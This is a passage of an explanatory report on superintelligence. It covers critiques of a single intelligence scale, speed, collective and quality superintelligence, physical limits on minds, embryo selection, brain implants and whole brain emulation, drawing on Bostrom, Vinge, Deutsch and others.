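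Hutter distinguishes an intelligence explosion, which is a rapid increase to far beyond the human level, from an intelligence singularity, which is infinite intelligence in finite time. An upper limit on intelligence rules out the singularity, at least on the original scale, but it rules out the explosion only if humans are already near the limit. Hutter doubts that they are. People are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good argument that the series should end with us, though he cannot rule out that it does.

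The AI researcher François Chollet is more inclined to think that there is little room for improvement above human intelligence. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, he calls intelligence a conversion ratio with an upper bound and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder". Once the ball is very round, further polishing hardly matters. The mathematics of AIXI also implies an upper limit on intelligence, but it does not show how close humans are to that limit.

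### The case against a single order

A more radical objection is that no such scale exists, bounded or not. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the writer Kevin Kelly (2017) criticised Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line from a small animal to a genius, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". On his website, The Technium, he concluded that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept". He had already described human intelligence, in *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), as a society of intelligences that occupies a small corner of the possible kinds.

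Chollet raised a different objection in a 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* reproduces his summary, which says that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Chollet thinks that a brain is one part of a system that also includes a body, other people and a culture, and that our environment now limits our intelligence more than our brains do.

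Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the most careful version of the argument against a single scale. Suppose someone lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one, and combines the results to give a system an intelligence of 3.56. They argue that another, about equally plausible model will always give a very different number. The Legg-Hutter score has the same problem, since its weights depend on the reference machine and on a preference for simplicity that one can reasonably reject.

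Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". For example, researchers can alter a picture so slightly that no person notices and still make an image classifier mislabel it. If intelligence is measured on a single scale, such an absurd mistake suggests that the system is far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it reveals only a blind spot, as optical illusions do in people. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test is weak evidence of what else a machine can do.

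The best evidence for a single scale comes from humans. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. But this evidence covers only one species, and Legg and Hutter warn against extending it to machines. A computer could combine separate programs for number sequences, shapes and verbal analogies, get a respectable IQ score and be useless at everything else.

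Today's AI models may share a common factor of their own. Genewein and colleagues mention "benchmark stitching", which puts models on a common scale even if researchers tested them on different benchmarks. Such a scale can work well as long as the models' abilities tend to rise together, perhaps because companies train them in similar ways. It might not fit people, or a machine built on different principles.

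### Superintelligence without a scale

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this criticism. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they answer "No". They add that animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open between AI and humans.

A small change to the table shows that the logic of this reply is sound. If the machine had scored 0.7 in the maze, it would have beaten the human in all three environments and ranked higher with any positive weights, so nobody would have to agree on the weights. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. Dominitz and Manski report near-consensus that one should discard dominated options, although there is no single best way to choose among the rest. Kelly's conclusion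 therefore does not follow, because "smarter than humans" can have a clear meaning even if most pairs of minds have no definite order.

However, no agent can dominate another across all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing an environment that, once two agents act differently, rewards one of them forever and the other never again. Even a superintelligence would do worse than a goldfish in an environment that rewarded only what the goldfish does. The reply therefore needs a limited list of domains, which Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" supplies. Excluding environments designed to favour a particular agent loses nothing important.

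His phrase "virtually all" causes more trouble, because a single exception can matter a great deal. A system might outperform people in 999 domains out of 1,000 and be worse only at noticing its own mistakes. It would easily qualify by a simple count, but that one weakness could spoil its work in all the other domains. Accounting for this requires weighting the domains after all.

The comparison with chimpanzees is also less direct than it looks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that human intelligence put people on the moon. But that took centuries of accumulated science and a very large organisation, and a single person without either would have got no further than a chimpanzee. This is Chollet's point about culture. The gap Yudkowsky and Soares describe is therefore partly between civilisations and animals. This weakens the analogy, but the analogy still has some force because an AI system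 can learn from the same accumulated science.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will remain better than AI at some things as long as it works differently from a brain, so a system that beats us at virtually everything is unlikely. The logic of dominance cannot refute this prediction. They may be right about the near future, and the uneven abilities of existing systems fit their view. But a different design does not guarantee a lasting human advantage. Pocket calculators work nothing like brains, yet people no longer outperform them in any part of arithmetic.

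Once Yudkowsky and Soares give up the single quantity, they can no longer say how much more intelligent one mind is than another. Dominance can establish that one mind is ahead of another, but not that it is twice as intelligent or as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that a curve of exponentially growing intelligence also needs a linear order on its vertical axis. Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion can avoid this problem by predicting something countable, such as how many months AI systems will need for research that would take today's human researchers ten years.

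## In what ways could a mind surpass a human one, and what would still limit it?

In 1993 Vinge distinguished two ways a mind might surpass a human one. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is "more than cranking up the clock speed", although he found it hard to say what else it would involve.

To illustrate the weak form, Vinge imagined a prisoner whose captors think a million times more slowly. A year for the prisoner is about 32 seconds for the captors, so the prisoner could plan for fifty years during one of their half-hour meetings. Vinge expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time. His own figures suggest it would happen sooner, because one week at that speed is about 19,000 years of thought, and he later says that a mind of fixed capacity would resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

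Vernor Vinge introduced strong superhumanity by asking whether a dog's mind, sped up enormously, would gain any human insight from "a thousand years of doggy living". Presumably it would not, because extra time would not give the dog's mind the structure it lacks. The original version of his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), adds that the dog's mind might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

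Bostrom (1998), in *FAQ*, a post to a mailing list, made the same distinction between weak and strong superintelligence. He noted that no amount of speed would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human's, and that some people think a strong superintelligence could be similarly out of reach for us. But he warned that the distinction may not be "at all clear-cut", partly because a human mind with enough time can change how it thinks. For example, multiplying large numbers is easier in decimal notation than in Roman numerals. A fast mind might invent thousands of such improvements and eventually differ from ours in more than speed.

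The dog argument shows that speed is not enough for a mind that lacks certain abilities, such as language, but it leaves open whether humans lack any comparable ability.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence. Grace summarises them in *Superintelligence 5*, another post from her reading group.

| Form | What it does | Work that suits it | Work that does not |
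|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Thinks as a human does, but faster | Long arguments in which each step depends on the last | Anything that has to wait for the outside world |
| Collective | Combines many smaller minds | Jobs that split into parts, such as checking a huge program | Jobs that one mind must do in sequence |
| Quality | Thinks in ways that humans cannot in practice | Problems that more people or more years would not solve | Routine jobs that only need more hands |

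Grace suspects that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, because it does not have to divide up the work or spend time communicating. Groups benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but she argues that one fast mind could try different approaches at different times. This assumes the mind can really change its approach, whereas a person who had careers in ten fields would bring many of the same habits to each.

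Bostrom says the forms of superintelligence differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do itself, but have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. A fast mind could use its extra thinking time to design a higher-quality mind, and a higher-quality mind could design faster hardware.

The claim of equal indirect reach applies only to a mind already capable of researching better minds. A dog's mind would never manage this however much it was sped up, but a sped-up human mind probably would. Evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, so a search for better designs can succeed even if the searcher starts out ignorant. Even then, equal indirect reach does not determine how long the work would take.

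### What a thousandfold speed-up changes

A researcher who thinks at 1,000 times human speed could do a year's thinking in 8.8 hours. But a cell culture that takes a month to grow would still take a month, which would feel to the researcher like 83 years.

Suppose a project needs eleven months of thinking and one month of growing cells. A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster than a human finishes the thinking in about eight hours but still has to wait a month for the cells, so the project takes a month and eight hours instead of a year. The thousandfold increase in thinking speed makes the project less than twelve times faster. Thinking a million times faster would save only another eight hours. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law.

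The researcher could shorten the wait by planning experiments more carefully, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. Genewein and colleagues point out that simulations help only if they are precise enough, which is a problem for complex systems such as weather, living organisms, economies and societies. Speed would therefore help more in mathematics than in medicine.

*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes Bostrom on larger speed-ups. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulated brain could read a book within seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the emulation could watch it fall for "several hours", though a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table, so a little over an hour is closer. A ten-second answer from the friend would seem to last 28 hours. Grace mentions that such a mind might partly avoid this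 slowness by being very small or living in a virtual world.

### Are organisations already superintelligent?

Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded companies and the scientific community, but his 2014 book allows for a collective superintelligence. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, the book defines it as a system of many smaller intellects whose performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system".

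No existing organisation meets this standard, so it isn't the change of mind it sounds like. If companies and research communities are themselves cognitive systems, each would have to vastly outperform itself to qualify. The standard also depends on the date. Someone applying it in the Stone Age might have to count modern humanity, which has eradicated smallpox and landed a probe on a comet, as superintelligent.

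A large organisation can design an airliner, which no individual could do alone, but it thinks slowly. Grace gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company did its thinking months or years earlier, when it wrote the procedures and decided to have someone there. On a quick task, then, an organisation is only about as clever as the member who is present, which is a good reason to deny that it exceeds humans in virtually all domains.

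It is also unclear how much an organisation gains by growing. Bostrom's book imagines a planet with a million times our population and, on one assumption about how rare genius is, 700,000 living scientists of the calibre of Newton or Einstein. A commenter on Grace's post objected that Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. There are far more trained composers today than in the eighteenth century, but not a thousand of Mozart's calibre. By the commenter's count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot keep up with most of their colleagues' work.

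Other readers answered that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One reader, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first experiments were fairly simple and won a Nobel Prize. Some years later, a publishable experiment might require stacking two sheets with another material between them, attaching tiny wires, and keeping every surface perfectly clean. The organisational explanation also seems to imply that shrinking science to its size in the 1700s would leave today's rate of progress unchanged, which this reader doubted.

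If poor organisation is the main problem, a collective superintelligence whose machines share knowledge well could largely avoid it, but if the easy discoveries are gone, it would face the same hard problems we do.

### Is quality a separate form?

Bostrom supports the idea of quality superintelligence by comparing humans with other animals, and people who have a particular mental ability with people who lack it. For example, people with congenital amusia can be otherwise normal but unable to recognise a simple tune. If some human abilities depend on specialised circuits, other minds might have circuits that no human has. Grace's summary mentions the human visual system, which interprets a scene almost instantly. A machine could have something equally powerful for a subject that we have to reason through slowly.

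David Deutsch, a physicist who helped found quantum computing, thinks that people can already understand anything that any mind can. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply, in *The Beginning of Infinity*, to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can provide them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. He thinks that claiming we lack something no such aid could provide amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he compares to believing in the supernatural.

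The second half of this reply is weak. If another kind of mind could explain something that we could not, that thing would still have an explanation, so Deutsch needs a separate reason to think that every explanation is within human reach.

In *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch argues that a brain can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory. If an alien had a special circuit for some concept, that circuit would also be a computer, so engineers could build an artificial one and connect it to a human brain. Deutsch even thinks that someone could give an ape a human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons. He therefore seems to agree with Vinge that an animal would need rewiring, but they disagree about whether humans would need it too.

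Patel objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey and struggle to add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch answered that they lack the knowledge and a culture that would make them want it, but that their brains do not prevent them from acquiring either. Patel then cited identical twins raised apart, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that parents might respond to some unidentified trait the twins share. This is possible, but an unidentified trait is a weak explanation for such a high correlation.

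One commenter on *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* objects that carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. Suppose a machine does a trillion arithmetic operations for each word it writes. A person doing one operation every ten seconds with pencil and paper would need about 317,000 years to produce the first word, and might have no idea what the calculation was about. Another commenter grants that a person whose brain was gradually enhanced might come to understand anything, but adds that they could not necessarily go back and explain it to their earlier self.

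Deutsch could be right in principle without ruling out quality superintelligence, because Bostrom defines it by what humans cannot do in practice. Deutsch accepts that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take humans longer than the age of the universe to solve. If humans could do everything with enough time and paper, quality superintelligence would in theory reduce to speed superintelligence. But the speed-up required might be so large that it would still make sense to treat quality as a separate form.

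A recent proof illustrates the disagreement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It would fill about 60,000 pages, and Landymore calls it "basically incomprehensible".

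At ten minutes a page, reading the proof would take 10,000 hours, or about five working years. Deutsch's view allows for human minds being limited by time in this way. Alpöge also expects most of the proof to be unnecessary. A short proof that no mathematician could grasp even after years of study would be stronger evidence against Deutsch's view.

David Manheim (Davidmanheim, 2025) suggests in *Davidmanheim's Shortform* that whether people can follow a superhuman mind's ideas may depend on the domain. People can mostly follow the games of superhuman chess programs, even when the style is alien. He is less sure about AlphaGo's famous move 37, which may have been beyond human understanding or may only have required experts to rethink Go. In domains less confined than a board game, there may be more room for ideas that we cannot follow.

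### How much room is there above humans?

The brain's hardware is much slower than electronics. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which can switch billions of times a second, with neurons, which it says fire at most a hundred times a second. Some neurons fire several hundred times a second, but this hardly affects the argument. At a billion switches a second, a transistor can switch ten million times for each time a neuron fires. Even if it took 1,000 switches in a row to reproduce the effect of one firing, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

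This argument is about what hardware permits and is not a forecast. It leaves out the computation that determines whether a neuron fires. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that computation needed a chain of well over 1,000 switches, but they acknowledge that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take. According to Grace's summary, electronic components can also communicate about two million times faster than neurons, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull.

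Machines are also easy to copy. Training a surgeon takes decades and produces one surgeon, whereas the owner of a trained AI system can make thousands of copies as fast as computers can transfer the files. Genewein and colleagues point out that a copy can include everything the original learned from experience. Identical systems can also directly share what they learn by averaging the changes that learning makes to their internal settings, while people have to share most of their experience in words. But watching someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn from them. A recording may show which drug a doctor prescribed but not the symptom that made it the right choice.

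A mind could also surpass a human one by holding more in working memory. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at once. Writing things down helps, but a reader can still think about only a few of the written items at a time.

Some differences favour humans. Genewein and colleagues note that brain-like analog computation could in principle use less energy than digital computation. They also discuss an argument by N. Lawrence that because people can communicate far less than they process, they have to compress what they know into deep concepts. Machines that exchange data in bulk may never need to do this. Models trained on human writing seem to acquire human concepts to some degree, but it is unclear whether this is enough.

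Better hardware would matter little if people already made nearly the best decisions possible. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) examines whether they do, using research on human experts. Experts learn to recognise familiar situations and notice what matters in them. When a situation is new, they simulate it mentally. A firefighter, for example, imagines how a rescue harness would pull on someone's body before attaching it. Both skills require good feedback. Weather forecasters soon learn whether they were right and become skilled, but stockbrokers often do not.

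Sotala's best evidence of room for improvement comes from forecasting tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, had no special expertise in most of the topics, but they made more accurate predictions than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified data. Tetlock measured error with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and always saying 50% gets 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other participants 0.37, which is roughly what someone would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 65% and 57% respectively. The superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

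Much of the superforecasters' success came from considering many factors that could make a prediction true or false. Sotala argues that an AI could improve on human simulation and pattern recognition, perhaps enough to master fields that are now too hard for us. The tournaments make this plausible because they show that most people predict less accurately than is possible, but they do not show how much the superforecasters could still be improved on.

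### Limits on any intelligence

Some predictions fail because information is missing. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, forecasting twenty days further ahead with the same accuracy would require initial measurements about 1,000 times more precise. A cleverer forecaster could choose better places to measure but would still need the measurements. Even AIXI, the theoretical upper bound on intelligence, has to learn from data.

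History may be harder to predict than the weather. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that the twentieth century would surely have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody could have known how. Lawrence concludes from such uncertainty that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to assume that humans are close to them.

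The speed of light limits how large a fast mind can be. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth, which would feel like 11 minutes to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. If such a mind were spread across the planet, its parts would have to work separately for long stretches, much like people in an organisation.

Erasing information also requires a minimum amount of energy, a limit known as Landauer's principle. A brain uses about 20 watts, which at body temperature is enough to erase roughly 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Bostrom put the brain's processing power at no more than about 10^17 operations a second. If each operation erases one bit, a computer could in principle do tens of thousands of times as much with the same power. However, total computing power cannot grow exponentially forever because, as Bostrom notes, even a civilisation expanding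 through space at the speed of light would gain volume only in proportion to the cube of time.

Faster computers help little with some problems because the work required grows too quickly. If the work doubles with every item added, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more items in the same time. Genewein and colleagues add that such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate answers can take much less computation. A delivery company, for example, loses little by using a route slightly longer than the shortest one. Some of the supposed limits are also conjectures. AI systems have produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that certain logic problems take exponentially growing time in the worst case.

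The limits from logic are firmer. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. A superintelligent computer could not do this either, but it could answer the question for far more programs than we can.

It is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular goal, such as curing ageing. Curing ageing would break no known law of physics, and some animals age extremely slowly. But a superintelligence might have to wait decades to confirm that a treatment worked in people, unless it could simulate a human body accurately or find an early sign that reliably predicted the result.

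## Could human brains be enhanced or copied until they were superintelligent?

The modern version of Good's specially bred men and women uses in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which often produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and estimate which would become the child with the highest IQ, and the parents can choose that embryo.

### Choosing among embryos

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, worked out how much this could achieve. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

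gain = m(n) × 7.5 IQ points

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The 7.5 is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, of the genetic differences between siblings. It is easy to see where such a number could come from. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 in the population, so its variance is 15², or 225. If genes account for half of that variance, and siblings differ by half as much genetic variance as strangers do, a quarter of 225 remains, and its square root is 7.5. A blog post on the paper, *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), calls the figure conservative.

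The third column below applies this formula. The last gives the estimates in *How to Make Superbabies*, which assume a less accurate prediction.

| Embryos | m(n) | Gain with perfect genetic prediction | Gain with a realistic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | about 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | about 6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | – |

Selecting from a thousand embryos instead of ten adds only about 13 IQ points, even with perfect prediction, and few couples could produce close to a thousand. The critical essay *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calls even ten healthy embryos optimistic.

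Perfect prediction would require knowing how every relevant genetic variant affects intelligence, which nobody knows. Companies use a polygenic score, which adds up the tiny estimated effects of very many variants. According to *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence*, such scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive ability among unrelated people. Part of this predictive power comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing among one couple's embryos. For example, parents' genes may affect the home they provide, but all their children share that home.

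The critical essay estimated that scores of this kind could explain at most 14% of the variance within families, which would give about 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. The American company Nucleus Genomics has since reported about 19% in siblings of European ancestry. The essay's ceiling may be lower because it came from short, unreliable tests, which make genes look less important than they are. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* explains that the company's most striking number, 14.3 points, is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos, while the expected gain over an average embryo is 7.2. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* puts the gain from a predictor sold by a competitor, Herasight, at 6 to 9 points.

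The estimates therefore agree fairly well, but they all come from models. Nobody has yet followed children chosen this way into adulthood. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the American advertising industry's watchdog found in September 2026 that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy for IQ and other traits, and that the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had already rejected the clinical use of such screening.

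Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, adds that researchers derived most scores from Europeans, so predictions are noisier for everyone else. The scores also depend on the society that produced the data. An educational achievement score derived from sixteenth-century women would predict nothing about achievement today, because hardly any of those women had access to education.

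A gain of 7 points is smaller than the typical change in one person's score between two tests a month apart, which the critical essay puts at 8 points. Even a gain of 24 points would only raise an average child to a level that about one person in nineteen already exceeds. Selection could still matter for a whole society. If every family gained 7.2 points and the spread stayed the same, more than four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. They would be better scientists, on average, but not superintelligences, and they would take more than twenty years to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom expected the effects over fifty years to be "likely not drastic".

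### Breeding several generations in a laboratory

Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in iterated embryo selection, which would compress many generations into a few years. A laboratory would select the best embryos, turn stem cells from them into eggs and sperm, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the eggs and sperm would take six months or less to mature, so ten rounds might take about five years.

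If each round of ten embryos added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115, but the true figure would be lower because each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. Inbreeding is also a problem, because closely related embryos are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful variant. The laboratory would therefore need many donors or would have to use part of its selection to remove such variants. Even so, *Iterated embryo selection* describes a possible increase of several standard deviations and calls the method a potential path to superintelligence.

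Whether genetic enhancement could make people superintelligent depends on whether polygenic scores still predict intelligence far outside the range in which anyone has tested them. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found a linear relationship between genetic scores and adult cognitive and educational outcomes in existing people. Those three standard deviations above the mean on the genetic score were one to two standard deviations ahead in those outcomes. But nobody has observed a person ten standard deviations above the mean, and variants that help one at a time might do harm when a child has nearly all of them. An IQ of 200 would also mean little, because the scale ranks people against one another and fewer than one in 70 billion should score that high.

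Biologists have not solved how to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, a step needed to breed embryos repeatedly. Sparrow (2013), who named this repeated breeding "in vitro eugenics", thought the step might be possible "in the not-too-distant future". Biologists have produced healthy mice from eggs and sperm made this way, but by the end of 2025 nobody had reported a human birth from such cells.

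If all of it worked, the resulting people might be much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, which would meet Bostrom's 1990s definition of superintelligence. Their neurons would still fire slowly and their skulls would still limit the size of their brains, so a large research field would probably outperform any one of them. Even if the laboratory work started tomorrow, the first of them wouldn't be old enough to do research until the 2050s.

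### Connecting a brain to a computer

Brain–computer interfaces could enhance adults, so they would not require such a wait. A surgeon places electrodes in or on the brain, and software translates the signals they record into cursor movements or words.

In his 2014 book, Bostrom doubts that brain-computer interfaces are a promising route for healthy people, mainly because their thinking is limited by how quickly they understand information, not how quickly they receive it. The eyes already send the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is very good at interpreting them. Someone struggling with a difficult proof can already see the whole page, so a faster connection would not help unless it also improved the parts of the brain that do the understanding. Linking two brains directly is harder still, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. The pattern for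 "cow" in one person's brain would be meaningless in another's, so some system would have to translate between them, which language already does without surgery.

The case for brain implants is mostly about output. Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink, often complains that people send information to computers far too slowly, for example by typing with their thumbs. The linguist Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimate that speech carries roughly 39 bits a second. The eyes take in about 250,000 times as much. If people think much faster than they can speak, an implant could transmit the thoughts that speech is too slow to convey.

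Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, of the California Institute of Technology, argued in 2024 that reading the brain directly would yield little more information than people already express through their actions. They examined activities such as typing, playing video games and memorising packs of cards, and estimated that people do all of them at around 10 bits a second. In their view, thought itself is about that slow. Their estimate may be too low for mental images, since an architect can perhaps picture a staircase in more detail than she could draw in a minute. But reading that image from her brain would at best save her the time spent drawing, without improving the design.

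Brain implants have not yet matched ordinary speech, which runs at about 160 words a minute. In 2023 a Stanford team decoded the attempted speech of a woman with motor neurone disease at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong. A team in San Francisco reached 78 words a minute with a similar error rate in a woman paralysed by a stroke. A year later researchers at the University of California, Davis, got about 97% of words right, but at roughly 32 words a minute. Neuralink's first patient moved a cursor at about 8 bits a second. These devices greatly help people who could barely communicate, but they would not yet benefit a healthy person.

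A better implant could connect someone to a powerful AI model, and together they might outperform every unaided human. Whether the person would then be superintelligent depends on how much they contribute. The criterion that Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected is useful here: if the AI does virtually as well alone, the implant has not made the person superintelligent.

### Vinge's easier road

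In 1993, Vinge thought that intelligence amplification was probably "a much easier road" to superhumanity than pure AI. He argued that in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved", whereas AI researchers have to work out what a mind is and then build one from nothing. He claimed that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

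His practical proposals included computers that people could use away from a desk, decision-support software that its users could guide, and better tools for meetings. He expected the most from the Internet, which he thought might bring about the singularity before anything else did. He gave Usenet, a network of discussion groups whose members helped one another keep computer systems running, as an early example.

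People already carry networked computers in their pockets and use them to work together. In 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers used his blog to invite anyone to help him find a new proof of a theorem by posting comments. A few dozen people took part and had the main ideas within about seven weeks. The collaboration was impressive, but the mathematics was still recognisably the kind that its participants did alone.

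Vinge also suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. The amateurs were especially good at deciding which program to consult and when to trust it. But chess programs kept improving, and a human partner can now add very little.

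The same thing seems to happen outside chess. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were much weaker than today's. Vinge was probably right that starting from a human mind makes the first steps easier, but the human part of the team does not improve, so its contribution shrinks as the machine gets better.

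Groups of people have more room to improve, because organisation matters as well as talent. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks including puzzles and negotiations over scarce resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at others. Their results depended only weakly on the average or highest intelligence of their members, and more on how evenly people took turns to speak and how well they read one another's emotions. Other researchers have since found a larger role for individual intelligence, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, people who worked in teams predicted events more accurately than people who worked alone.

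None of this suggests that better-run groups would become superintelligent. A team that listens well may make fewer mistakes, but its members still read, talk and think at human speed. Improvements to institutions also spread slowly. AI systems are now the tools that most rapidly increase what groups can do, which makes this route hard to separate from AI.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation might avoid the limits of biology altogether. Its main attraction is that it wouldn't require a theory of intelligence. If engineers copied every relevant detail of a brain accurately enough, the copy should think as the original did, just as someone can photocopy a poem without understanding it.

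The first stage is scanning. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how far this had progressed by autumn 2025.

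| Brain or sample | Neurons | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete maps; models reproduce some basic behaviours |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, corrected maps of a female brain and a male central nervous system; models predict some neural responses |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | 523 million synapses detected; people have corrected only a small fraction of the neurons |
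| Human temporal cortex, about 1 mm³ | About 16,000 cells identified | 104 neurons fully corrected |

The human sample is 0.00007% of a brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million blocks of that size. Storing the images would require 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or at least 2 billion one-terabyte drives. Compression might reduce the storage needed by a factor of up to 128.

Cost is a larger obstacle. Mapping the first worm cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron, and recent work on larval zebrafish cost about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are much larger and more tangled than a larval zebrafish's. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron. The price fell about 165-fold in the four decades after the first worm map, and at the same average rate it would take roughly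 seventy more years to reach one cent. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on two prices from different animals, and the price could reach one cent considerably sooner because AI has recently made tracing neurons much cheaper.

The second stage is translation, which means turning the map into a working model. The map does not show how strongly each connection acts or how it changes with experience, and electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine this. Researchers can fill some of the gaps by recording living neurons, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The nearest attempt covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish brain, but it recorded too slowly to pick up individual signals. The most recorded in a mouse is about a million neurons, around 1% of the brain.

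Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which only has to match the behaviour. A language model trained on someone's diary would be a simulation. It would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing.

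By this standard, impressive models can still be far from emulations. The fly models correctly predict how certain circuits behave during feeding and grooming, but brain models still largely leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons work. The worm is the most discouraging case because it has only 302 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986, yet nobody has faithfully emulated it. Translation therefore looks harder than scanning. This difficulty also weakens the photocopier argument, because someone has to know which details to copy. Zanichelli and colleagues call that question unresolved, and the necessary details could include hormones, individual proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

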